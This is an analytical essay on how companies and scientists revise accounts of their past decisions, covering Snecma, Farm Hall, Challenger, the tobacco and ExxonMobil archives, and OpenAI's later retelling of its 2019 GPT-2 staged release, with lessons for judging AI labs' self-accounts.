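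Anteby and Molnár obtained 309 of the 347 staff bulletins that Snecma published between 1953 and 1999. Two coders sorted all 5,622 pages by topic. About 95 pages covered work from the German collaboration without mentioning the Germans, and fewer than five mentioned them. For work from the GE collaboration, 292 pages left out the collaboration and 18 mentioned it. One article on the first orders for a new version of the CFM56 mentioned only in a footnote that Snecma had developed the engine with GE, "as we all know".

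Anteby and Molnár call this *structural omission*. When the editors did mention foreigners, they usually added something patriotic, which Anteby and Molnár call *preemptive neutralization*. Oestrich's obituary ended by noting that he had become a French citizen. More than half of the 18 pages on GE gave a patriotic reason for the partnership, for example, that the French government had "requested and supported" it.

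Editors could do all this without printing anything false. In late 1999, the director of Snecma's Villaroche plant told staff that all the engines that had made the company famous over the past fifty years originated there. This was technically correct because the ATAR, which came from elsewhere, dated from 1948, just outside the fifty-year period.

The German engineers were common knowledge at Snecma, and some of the 70 retirees Anteby interviewed talked about GE colleagues when describing their own work. When asked about the company's history, however, they mostly described events in France. In all but four interviews, retirees described the CFM56 as made by Snecma and did not mention GE. Anyone interviewing former lab employees should therefore ask about their daily work before asking about the lab's history.

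The study doesn't show how often the editors would have named a partner if they had nothing to hide, which makes its findings harder to apply to other companies. An article about delivery dates has little reason to mention GE, especially if every reader knows about the partnership. It would help to count how often GE's own newsletters named Snecma. GE had no French pride to protect, so if it left out its partner just as often, patriotism would be a weaker explanation. Anteby and Molnár also acknowledge that a study of one firm can't show how common such forgetting is. They describe the omissions as deliberate, but more than a dozen editors worked on the bulletins over the years, and some may simply have copied the style of earlier issues.

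### How wrongdoing fades

Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues (2016), in *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility*, ask how people come to forget cases where a company did real harm. They begin with HealthSouth, an American hospital company whose chief executive was accused in 2003 of inflating profits by $1.4 billion. New managers removed his name from the conference centre and all traces of him from the website, and closed the company museum. The company recovered its reputation, and few people now mention the scandal alongside Enron's.

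Mena and colleagues use the term "forgetting work" for efforts to help this process along. Soon after an event, a company can try to change how people see the harm or who they blame. When investigators found horse meat in British supermarket products labelled as beef, one grocer took out newspaper advertisements saying the meat posed no health risk. The claim was true, but it moved the discussion away from whether the grocer had deceived its customers.

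A company can later silence the people who remember what happened. Workers at an oil field in San Luis Obispo, California, kept quiet about a large spill for nearly forty years, partly because they feared punishment and partly because the subject had become taboo. Companies can also remove reminders of the past, as an Australian steel company did when it took down monuments to workers who had died in accidents. The tobacco industry, whose internal files courts later opened, produced false evidence that smoking was harmless.

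A company's efforts to make people forget harm it caused tend to fail when the harm was severe and the blame clear, or when the people who remember are powerful and well organised. They are also harder when many consistent records exist outside the company's control. According to Mena and colleagues, a prompt apology with real changes makes people forget faster, so fading memories don't always indicate a cover-up.

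Their paper presents a theoretical model illustrated with other researchers' cases, and they collected no new data to test it. They admit that the model may make companies look more calculating than they are. Much forgetting happens without deliberate effort, because staff leave and journalists turn to other stories. The success rate of forgetting work also seems hard to measure, since the most successful cases would be missing from the sample.

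The harm from forgetting is better documented. Mena and colleagues cite Peter Madsen's research on American coal mines, which found that firms learned something from disasters at other companies but forgot it over time, and forgot smaller accidents much faster. If AI labs are similar, they will tend to forget the lessons of near misses, which are also the events outsiders are least likely to know about.

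### The case for a shared story

A stable story can be useful, even if it is simplified. Denison (1989) describes the view that widely shared beliefs do more than explicit rules to help an organisation's members agree and act together. David Whetten, whom Anteby and Molnár quote, argues that organisations can also signal that they intend a recent commitment to last. If everyone at a lab believes "we delay models when the safety work isn't finished", an engineer who asks for a delay will find it easier to get one. This could be true even if the lab's first famous delay was actually caused by a chip shortage.

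I think this is a good reason for a lab to have such a story, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe it. A legislator deciding whether voluntary delays work needs to know why the first one happened. The story can also harm the lab if staff come to think safety delays are easy, when nobody there has ever had to give up revenue for one.

A lab can act on an account of events and still keep the means to correct it. Weick's example is firefighters, who post lookouts based on what they know about a fire but also plan at least two escape routes in case they are wrong. In Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, the management scholar Sally Maitlis recommends that leaders bring in diverse expertise and give staff ways to report anomalies before people get used to them. Keeping the original emails would also help a lab correct its account.

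### Signs of retelling in a lab's account

If AI labs retell their past as other companies do, the motives in their accounts should become more consistent over time. For example, if Anthropic's later accounts of its training delay drop Amodei's word "primarily", the lesser reasons will have disappeared from the story. Speakers also drop qualifications innocently, mainly to save time, so an omission from a short speech is weak evidence. Omitting the same reason from a long, detailed history would be stronger evidence, particularly if that reason was commercial.

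Labs' accounts are also likely to leave out internal disagreement. Snecma's bulletins described the GE partnership as one of equals, but the company's elected labour council had warned in 1973 against becoming "a subcontractor to GE". Researchers can still read that warning because the council published its own documents and the French national library kept them. When a lab writes "we decided", any objections are most likely to survive in documents that its communications staff don't edit, such as resignation letters and the private notes of people who lost the argument.

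Luck is harder to detect. Rosenzweig (2007) describes a *halo effect* in business, where people who know that a company did well financially also think well of its less tangible qualities. On this view, many supposed causes of success are better understood as results of it. A lab that tested a model for three days and then saw no serious misuse may later say that three days was the right amount of testing. One could check this against another release that had about as much testing but went badly. If executives call three days careful in one case and rushed in the other, they are judging the testing by what happened afterwards.

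## When recordings and opened archives tested the official story

Companies write newsletters and shareholder letters for an audience, so researchers learn more from them about what a company told people than about what it knew. To test an account properly, researchers need records that its authors never expected outsiders to read. Such records have become public about Germany's wartime nuclear physicists, NASA, the American tobacco companies and the oil company ExxonMobil. They have settled less than many people hoped, and in NASA's case the investigators' own account needed the most correction.

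### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in Germany's wartime uranium research, published an account of it in 1947. He wrote that German physicists had "consciously striven to keep control of the project" and had directed it towards a reactor, so they never had to decide whether to try for a bomb (quoted in Amand Lucas, *Europhysics News*, 2007). The journalist Robert Jungk went further in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), after interviewing Heisenberg and a younger colleague, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He described the German physicists as conspiring to keep the bomb from Hitler, and as morally superior to the Americans who built one.

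The British and American governments already had evidence against this account. From July 1945, Allied intelligence held Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and eight other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On the evening of 6 August, after the BBC announced that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, Weizsäcker said the Germans had failed to build one "because all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the discoverer of nuclear fission, answered, "I don't believe that". The next day, Weizsäcker told Max von Laue that history would record that the Germans had developed a peaceful reactor and the Allies a "ghastly weapon of war". *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints these exchanges with a commentary.

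By 8 August the group had agreed on a memorandum saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany. Von Laue, the only one of the ten who had never worked on nuclear fission, later called the shared story the *Lesart*, German for a reading or version.

Outsiders learned of the recordings in stages. Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of the mission that captured the Germans, drew on them in a 1947 memoir without naming his source. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, quoted them in 1962. The full transcripts came out in 1992, 47 years after the conversations.

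Critics of the *Lesart* read the transcripts as showing scientists inventing a moral reason for a technical failure. At Farm Hall, the physicist Erich Bagge recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which everyone had said the work "must be done at once". Documents from the time are stronger evidence. Lucas cites an April 1939 letter in which Paul Harteck and an assistant told the German army about a possible new explosive that would give its first user an "unsurpassable advantage". In February 1942, Heisenberg told senior officials that a reactor would produce a new substance, now called plutonium, as explosive as uranium-235. At Farm Hall he said that the project first got large funds after a meeting that spring. A scientist seeking money may exaggerate what a project can deliver, but it would be odd for someone trying to steer a dictatorship away from bombs to promote a new explosive.

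Heisenberg's grasp of the physics is also in question. He told Hahn at Farm Hall that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and then tried to. If each fission releases two neutrons, about 80 doublings will split the $10^{24}$ or so atoms needed for a large explosion. Heisenberg took a neutron to travel about 6 centimetres between collisions, and treated its path as a random walk, in which the distance covered grows with the square root of the number of steps. The uranium would then need a radius of about

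$$6\sqrt{80} \approx 54 \text{ centimetres}$$

Heisenberg put the sphere's weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy calculate that a sphere this size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry, and that his method was also wrong. Eight days later he gave his colleagues a much better calculation, but Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that he had done it during the war. They conclude that the physicists had not refused to build a bomb they knew how to build. Hahn's reminder to Heisenberg that he used to give the figure as 50 kilograms fits poorly with this conclusion, but they take the conflicting figures as a sign of confusion.

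The transcripts also contain support for the reading more favourable to Heisenberg. On the evening of 6 August he said that he had never thought they would make a bomb, and that at the bottom of his heart he was "really glad". Klaus Gottstein, who had belonged to Heisenberg's institute for twenty years, builds on this relief in *New insights?* (2002). He writes that the physicists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but out of Germany's reach in wartime, and were glad to avoid a terrible choice. He says that Heisenberg never claimed to have sabotaged anything and that Jungk greatly exaggerated. Thomas Powers went much further in a 1993 book, portraying Heisenberg as having single-handedly denied Hitler the bomb.

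Gottstein's version fits the evidence far better than Powers's. But being glad that something was impossible is different from deciding against it, and over the years people can easily come to mistake one for the other.

Most historians thought the transcripts confirmed Mark Walker's 1989 book, which he had written from other archives, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). Walker had argued that German officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons in time for a war they hoped to win quickly, and that the scientists did not conspire to withhold them. The people with the most at stake did not change their minds. Weizsäcker said in 1993 that the transcripts confirmed everything the scientists had said in public. Powers and his fiercest opponent, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, each found quotations in them to support his own view.

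The transcripts could test the official story partly because ten frightened people contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves. The record also has gaps, because the listeners transcribed only what seemed important to them, reused the discs, and kept most of the text only in English translation. The more basic limit is that the listeners recorded the *Lesart* as it was being made, but the decisions about the bomb were by then three to six years old. The transcripts are therefore much better evidence of how that story formed than of what anyone intended in 1942.

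It remains an open question whether the *Lesart* was dishonest. Lucas calls it a conscious, self-serving revision of history, while Physics Today describes people struggling with guilt and shock. A clearer case of falsification came in 1957, when Bagge and another former detainee, Kurt Diebner, published Bagge's Farm Hall diary. They had edited it to suggest that the Germans never seriously thought of building a bomb. The published version left out Bagge's complaint that some of Germany's "best physicists" had not lifted a finger to help isolate uranium-235. Faulty memory can't explain the cut, because whoever made it had the original in front of them.

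### Bohr's unsent letters

Heisenberg had visited his old mentor Niels Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and they fell out over something Heisenberg said about atomic weapons. Jungk printed part of a letter from Heisenberg about the visit. Bohr read it in the 1957 Danish edition of Jungk's book and drafted several replies, but sent none of them.

Bohr's family had planned to keep the drafts closed until 2012, but they released eleven documents in February 2002, after Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* revived interest in the meeting. They wanted to avoid misunderstandings about the contents, according to *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* (Aaserud, 2002). Bohr had rejected Heisenberg's version of the visit. *New letters expose war-time secrets* (Durrani, 2002) reports that he did not believe German physicists had wanted to prevent a bomb.

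Bohr wrote this at least sixteen years after the meeting, so it isn't decisive evidence for the critics. The Niels Bohr Archive advised readers to treat the contents with caution, noting that Bohr repeatedly got the date of the meeting wrong. In his letter to Jungk, Heisenberg had also called his own version "an after the fact analysis" and doubted that every point was accurate. Jungk left out significant parts of that letter, as the historian Gerald Holton points out in American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, so the version Bohr was answering made Heisenberg sound more confident than he had been.

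Gottstein thinks the two accounts are compatible. Bohr remembered hearing that Germany was working on atomic weapons, and Heisenberg remembered trying to ask whether physicists everywhere might avoid building them. Both could be right if Bohr ended the conversation before Heisenberg got that far. However, most of the evidence for what Heisenberg meant to say comes from Heisenberg. Bohr's drafts had been locked away for decades, but they were still late recollections.

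### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned in a teleconference that cold weather might stop the seals from working, but managers decided to launch anyway.

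The official story of the Challenger accident came from NASA's critics. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which President Reagan set up within a week, described an agency under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule. Most readers of its report concluded that managers had knowingly taken risks with safety and broken their own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, believed this too.

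Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes working from NASA's documents on the boosters, which the Commission had obtained and deposited in the National Archives. The archive held more than 122,000 catalogued pages. There were also about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, and nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified in public. Vaughan compared the three most controversial apparent rule violations with NASA's written procedures and, in the thirteenth month of the project, found that the managers had followed the rules.

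For example, Commission members were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, which they took to mean that he had ignored a ban on flying. At NASA, though, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and allowed an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, a Commission member, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words in charts for other parts of the shuttle, where they showed that engineers had completed a standard safety procedure. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe", but the word was an official category of failure that also applied to more than 700 other parts.

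The Commission also misreported a document by Leon Ray, a NASA engineer. It said he had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977, but he had written that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable, and had listed ways to fix it. Ray later joined the team that carried out those fixes, and before the final teleconference both he and Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk, though what he wrote in 1977 could still be read as a warning about the design at the time.

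Vaughan argues that NASA came to accept the danger gradually. When a flight damaged the O-rings, engineers would analyse the damage and decide that the risk was acceptable. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement, which then served as a precedent when they found more damage. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organisation stop seeing a departure from the original standard as abnormal. The engineers who opposed the launch had produced many of the charts that made earlier launches look safe.

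The inquiry was well resourced, but it missed this because it had only three months and its members relied on summaries from investigators. They also searched a huge database by name and keyword, which separated documents from their context. Hindsight affected their choice of witnesses too. Of the fifteen working engineers who had taken part in the teleconference, the Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none who had favoured it, so anyone watching the hearings would have thought the engineers were united in opposition.

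The files were available by September 1986, eight months after the Challenger accident. Vaughan's book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, appeared in 1996, and most of the delay came from understanding the records, which included learning what NASA staff meant by ordinary words. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the board investigating that accident brought Vaughan in, and she wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

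Vaughan's account is still disputed. When she sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought the launch, and thought that an explanation based on culture left no room for individual choice. Vaughan also did her main interviews with five key NASA managers in 1992, when they had been blamed for the disaster for six years and had good reason to welcome a kinder account. She reduced this risk by studying the documents first and comparing each person's statements with what they had done at the time.

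Feynman's criticism is still partly right. He compared NASA to someone playing Russian roulette who takes each survival as a reason to pull the trigger again. Vaughan rejects the comparison because engineers analysed the damage before every flight. But she also says successful missions helped convince the engineers it was safe to fly, which was Feynman's point. Her evidence clears the managers of knowingly breaking rules much more than it clears NASA of bad reasoning, and she calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Pressure is also part of her account. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a 2025 Columbia Magazine article about her work, describes Thiokol's managers overruling their engineers under pressure from NASA.

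Critics of AI labs could easily repeat the Commission's mistake. Suppose someone leaks a form in which a lab's safety team rates a model's cyberattack risk as "severe but accepted". Before treating the form as damning, a reader would need to know whether the team writes this about every model, and what it does when it doesn't accept a risk. Twenty ordinary forms from other launches might be more useful for this than a second alarming one.

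### The tobacco files

In January 1954, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not harmful to health. In April 1994, the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. When people sued, the companies defended such statements as honest opinions about unsettled science.

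Their own files included very different opinions. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

This memo reached the public through a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages, and in May 1994 a box of them arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry that year and obtained tens of millions of pages through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Their settlement in May 1998 opened a warehouse of these papers to the public. That November, the companies settled with 46 other states and agreed to put their documents online. Glantz's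 university now runs a public archive of more than 14 million tobacco industry documents.

In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about addiction and the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009. The opened records largely settled the main question of fact, unlike the Farm Hall recordings.

Even an archive this large is incomplete. In 1985, Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, proposed removing certain research papers from the files. He suggested telling staff that this was a clear-out of "deadwood", and said nobody should make notes or lists of it. In 2004, Kessler fined Philip Morris and its parent company $2.75 million for continuing to delete old emails for more than two years after the court ordered them to preserve evidence. In 2002, a judge in Australia found that British American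 Tobacco's local company had destroyed thousands of documents, and he threw out its defence against Rolah McCabe, a smoker dying of lung cancer. An appeal court reversed his decision later that year, and lawyers still argue over when a company may lawfully destroy such files.

A missing memo proves little when staff have cleared out the files. Wells's plan is public only because his own memo about it survived, and nobody knows how many similar instructions were lost.

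The tobacco companies have often complained that critics quote the worst lines out of millions of pages. The complaint has some force, because if only one document in 100,000 contained a sentence that looked terrible but had an innocent explanation, an archive of 14 million would hold about 140 of them, enough to fill a book. Kessler's ruling is hard to dismiss this way because she found the same conduct at several companies over several decades. Researchers can also guard against cherry-picking by choosing documents by a fixed rule and counting them, as two historians of science did with ExxonMobil.

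### ExxonMobil's public and private statements

In 2015, journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil replied that it had "continuously, publicly and openly researched and discussed the risks of climate change". It accused the journalists of quoting selectively, published some of the documents itself, and invited people to read them all.

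Supran and Oreskes took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They collected 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and reports, and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles. They coded whether each document accepted or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans. One of them coded every document. To check the coding, both separately coded the same random sample of 36 documents, and they agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

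Some doubt was reasonable when the science was young. Supran and Oreskes therefore counted doubts that warming was happening only in documents dated after 1990, and doubts that humans were the cause only in documents dated after 1995. They chose these cutoffs because the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion in those years.

| Type of document | Took a position | Of these, accepted human-caused warming |
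|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 47 of 72 | 83% |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Internal | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. One from 1997 said the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Two years earlier, a primer that Mobil co-wrote for an industry group had rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing.

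The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without that rule, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 61% mixed acceptance with doubt and 22% expressed only doubt. But even without the rule, 14 of 18 internal documents (78%) accepted human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 5 of 26 advertorials (19%).

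The study also supports part of the company's account. Supran and Oreskes conclude that ExxonMobil described its scientific and internal work accurately, and that its researchers kept pace with the science of the time. They argue that the company told newspaper readers something different. A company can therefore say truthfully that it published its research openly and still leave a false impression of what it told the public.

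In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents, seven of them internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists had built or run. The researchers compared each projection with later temperatures, both directly over time and after allowing for differences between the expected and actual causes of warming, chiefly carbon dioxide.

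Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with what happened. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matches independent scientists' projections within the margin of uncertainty. The projections had average skill scores of 67% to 75%. A score of 75% means a forecast's typical error was a quarter of the error from assuming no warming.

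The comparison with independent scientists is better evidence of what the company knew than the fact that its forecasts came true. It shows that the company had about as much reason to believe its forecasts as universities and governments had to believe theirs. Judging by the outcome can mislead a reader through hindsight bias, because an executive in 1982 could not have known which forecast would turn out well, and a lucky guess would have scored just as highly. The company also acknowledged large uncertainties in its memos. In one from 1982, it estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 1.3°C to 3.1°C of warming, and that any warming would probably not be detectable before 1995.

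ExxonMobil disputes the 2017 conclusions. Vijay Swarup, a vice-president, objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that nearly all the other advertorials were about different subjects. They had since coded 1,448 advertisements and reported that the results strengthened their finding.

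Swarup's point about the merger is more serious. If Exxon wrote the frank memos and Mobil paid for the advertisements expressing doubt, the contrast could reflect two companies disagreeing rather than one contradicting itself. Supran and Oreskes cite a 1983 Mobil report which said that burning fossil fuels could warm the climate, though it noted considerable uncertainty about how severe the effects would be. Mobil therefore knew of the concern a decade before its main advertising campaign. They also say that their larger set of advertisements shows Exxon and Mobil each misleading the public separately. That is a better reply than their argument that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both firms, because inheriting responsibility doesn't show that either company knew at the time what was in the other's files.

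Both sides have interests. ExxonMobil paid an academic, Kimberly Neuendorf, for a critical review of the study, and Swarup cited the review without disclosing the payment. A charity, the Rockefeller Family Fund, helped pay for the original study. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input in some lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in those companies, and Supran and colleagues disclose both activities. But the documents and coding rules are public, so a sceptic can recode the advertisements without trusting either side.

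### What opened the records, and how long it took

| Records | Date of records | Opened | What opened them | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm Hall transcripts | 1945 | 1992 | Secret recording, then release by governments | 47 years |
| Bohr's drafts | 1957–1962 | 2002 | Decision by the family | About 45 years |
| NASA booster files | 1977–1986 | 1986 | Public inquiry | 9 years |
| Tobacco company files | 1950s onwards | 1994–1998 | Leak, then lawsuits | Over 40 years |
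| Exxon internal documents | 1977 onwards | 2015 | Journalists | 38 years |

NASA's files were opened quickly because seven people had died on live television and the president wanted answers within months. The other records stayed closed until many of the people involved had retired or died. Lawmakers won't wait forty years for similar records before passing AI laws that cite labs' accounts of their own decisions.

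Outsiders mostly force archives open where they already suspect wrongdoing, so we can't use opened archives to estimate how often companies' accounts are false. Suppose that 100 companies publish accounts of past decisions, that 20 of the accounts are seriously misleading, and that lawsuits and leaks open the files of 12 of those 20 companies but only 4 of the 80 honest ones. A historian studying the opened files would find that 12 of 16 companies, or 75%, had misled the public, when the true figure for all 100 companies is 20%.

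The bias can also favor companies that destroyed their files early or never wrote anything down, since they may escape suspicion altogether. ExxonMobil was easy to study partly because it had done serious climate research and documented it well. A rival that never asked its scientists about warming would have left no embarrassing forecasts. AI labs face the same incentive not to investigate, since a lab that tests its models thoroughly and records every worry gives future critics more to quote.

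To learn how often such accounts are accurate, researchers would need archives that opened for reasons unrelated to suspicion, such as a bankruptcy or a preset release date. The cases here are more useful for showing how accounts go wrong. At Farm Hall, German physicists recast a technical failure as a moral choice within a day. ExxonMobil said different things to different audiences through its scientists and its advertisements. Challenger's investigators misread routine paperwork as an admission of wrongdoing.

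## Checking an account against published pages: OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, is one of the few safety decisions by an AI lab that outsiders can check without a leak or a lawsuit. The company explained the decision publicly several times that year, while still deciding what to release. Six years later it explained the decision again to support a policy, and Miles Brundage, a former employee who had taken part, said the new explanation was wrong.

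### The 2019 posts

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it was withholding this version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version the same day. The misuses it imagined included misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing.

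OpenAI also withheld the model to give the field time to discuss its implications. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and hoped that others would use it as a case study. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

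In May, OpenAI added an update to the bottom of the same page. The company released the second-smallest version, shared the two larger ones with selected partners, and called its approach "staged release", meaning it would publish a family of models gradually and study the effects after each stage.

OpenAI published the promised six-month discussion in August, along with a third version of the model and a technical report on release strategies. It wrote that more than five groups had by then told it they had replicated GPT-2. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Software for detecting machine-written text was right less than 96% of the time, and OpenAI thought it would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, but it planned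 to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third version changed its mind. According to the technical report, staged release left time between models to analyse risks and benefits. MIT Technology Review wrote that the report concluded other developers could usefully follow the same process for their releases.

OpenAI released the full model in November. Readers in Cornell's study had given its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, so the added risk looked small. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release to give the field a complete test case.

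| 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Possible misuse of the full model; time for discussion; an experiment in publishing |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much lower misuse risk than the full model; many others could build something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Research with partners on misuse and benefits |
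| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Small gain in credibility; no strong evidence of misuse; completing the test case |

These are the parameter counts OpenAI used from August onwards. Its May update gives 117 million and 345 million for the first two versions, so someone comparing the posts could think there were more than four models.

### The 2025 account and Brundage's objection

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, to arrive in a "discontinuous moment". On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current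 one. It gives this as its reason for releasing systems gradually, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*.

OpenAI still relies on this lesson. It wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that an episode in which it paused internal access to a model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, praised most of the 2025 page but objected to its history of GPT-2. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", and that no part of it had been "premised on thinking of AGI as discontinuous" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Fortune). He also thought the page was setting up a burden of proof under which the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming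 evidence of imminent danger.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, which tells us little about who is right, and Brundage declined to add anything.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's 2025 description of its actions is accurate but incomplete. The company did at first withhold the full model, and the reason it gives, "concerns about malicious applications", is almost word for word what it wrote in February 2019. But the description omits the small version OpenAI released that day and the three releases that followed. Someone who read only the 2025 page might think the company had kept the finished model entirely private.

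Nolan also quoted Brundage as writing that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step". The May, August and November posts support this. The February announcement doesn't fit as well, because it contains no plan to release larger versions, only a promise to discuss the strategy again. MIT Technology Review described staged release as a change of position that OpenAI made in May.

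Later accounts obscure this change. In November 2019, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing with its "original staged release plan". It may have meant the plan from May, but a reader could easily take "original" to mean February. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes one staged release lasting nine months, which is accurate only if the stages began in February. OpenAI's staff may have intended all four stages from the start without announcing them. But based on what the company published, "we initially didn't release the model" describes the first three months about as well as "staged release" does.

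The news coverage also contains errors. Nolan writes that OpenAI "eventually" rolled out a partial version, but OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 with the announcement.

### Why OpenAI did it

None of OpenAI's 2019 posts about GPT-2 mentions AGI. The dangers OpenAI describes in them are fake news, spam and abuse, which people could worry about whether or not they expected AI to advance in sudden jumps.

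The best evidence for OpenAI's 2025 account is that the company did treat GPT-2 as practice. In its February post, OpenAI quoted its Charter, the statement of principles in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. It said GPT-2 might be the "early beginnings of such concerns", and in November it hoped its test case would help "developers of future powerful models". So its caution about GPT-2 was partly meant for later systems. But OpenAI also wrote in February that the concerns "may grow over time", and in August that it expected the problems of large models to grow too. That sounds more like an expectation of steady progress than of a sudden jump. A company that expects models to improve a little every year also has just as much reason to work out its publishing rules early as one that expects a sudden jump.

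Some older evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders worried about more dramatic scenarios. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) quotes a 2015 blog post by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, which discussed keeping AI development on isolated computers "beyond a certain checkpoint" and making self-improving software wait for human approval at each step. The essay is by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Altman's post supports the claim that people at the company once thought about a threshold, but it doesn't connect that view to GPT-2, which could not improve itself and sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

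The absence of AGI from the 2019 posts is some evidence that belief in a sudden jump was not an important reason for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI talked openly about AGI elsewhere, so it was not avoiding the subject altogether. But critics were already accusing the company of hype, and its staff had good reason to leave speculation about AGI out of a post about spam. Suppose a reader of the 2025 page gives a 50% chance that belief in a sudden jump was an important reason. Suppose also that the posts would have left out AGI 60% of the time if that belief was important, and 95% of the time if it was not. The absence then lowers the reader's estimate to about 39%.

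Brundage's denial lowers the estimate further, to about 22% if he would deny the belief 90% of the time when it played no important part and 40% of the time when it did. In the second case, he might deny it because he had forgotten it, never shared it, or had a reason to play it down. But Brundage is a named author of both the February post and the May update, so the posts and the denial are not independent evidence. If he never held the belief, he would have had no reason to write it down in 2019 or remember it in 2025, even if his colleagues held it. Raising the 40% to 60% to allow for this leaves the estimate at about 30%. The inputs are invented, but they show why a participant's flat denial and a public record that doesn't mention the belief together fall well short of proving that it played no important part.

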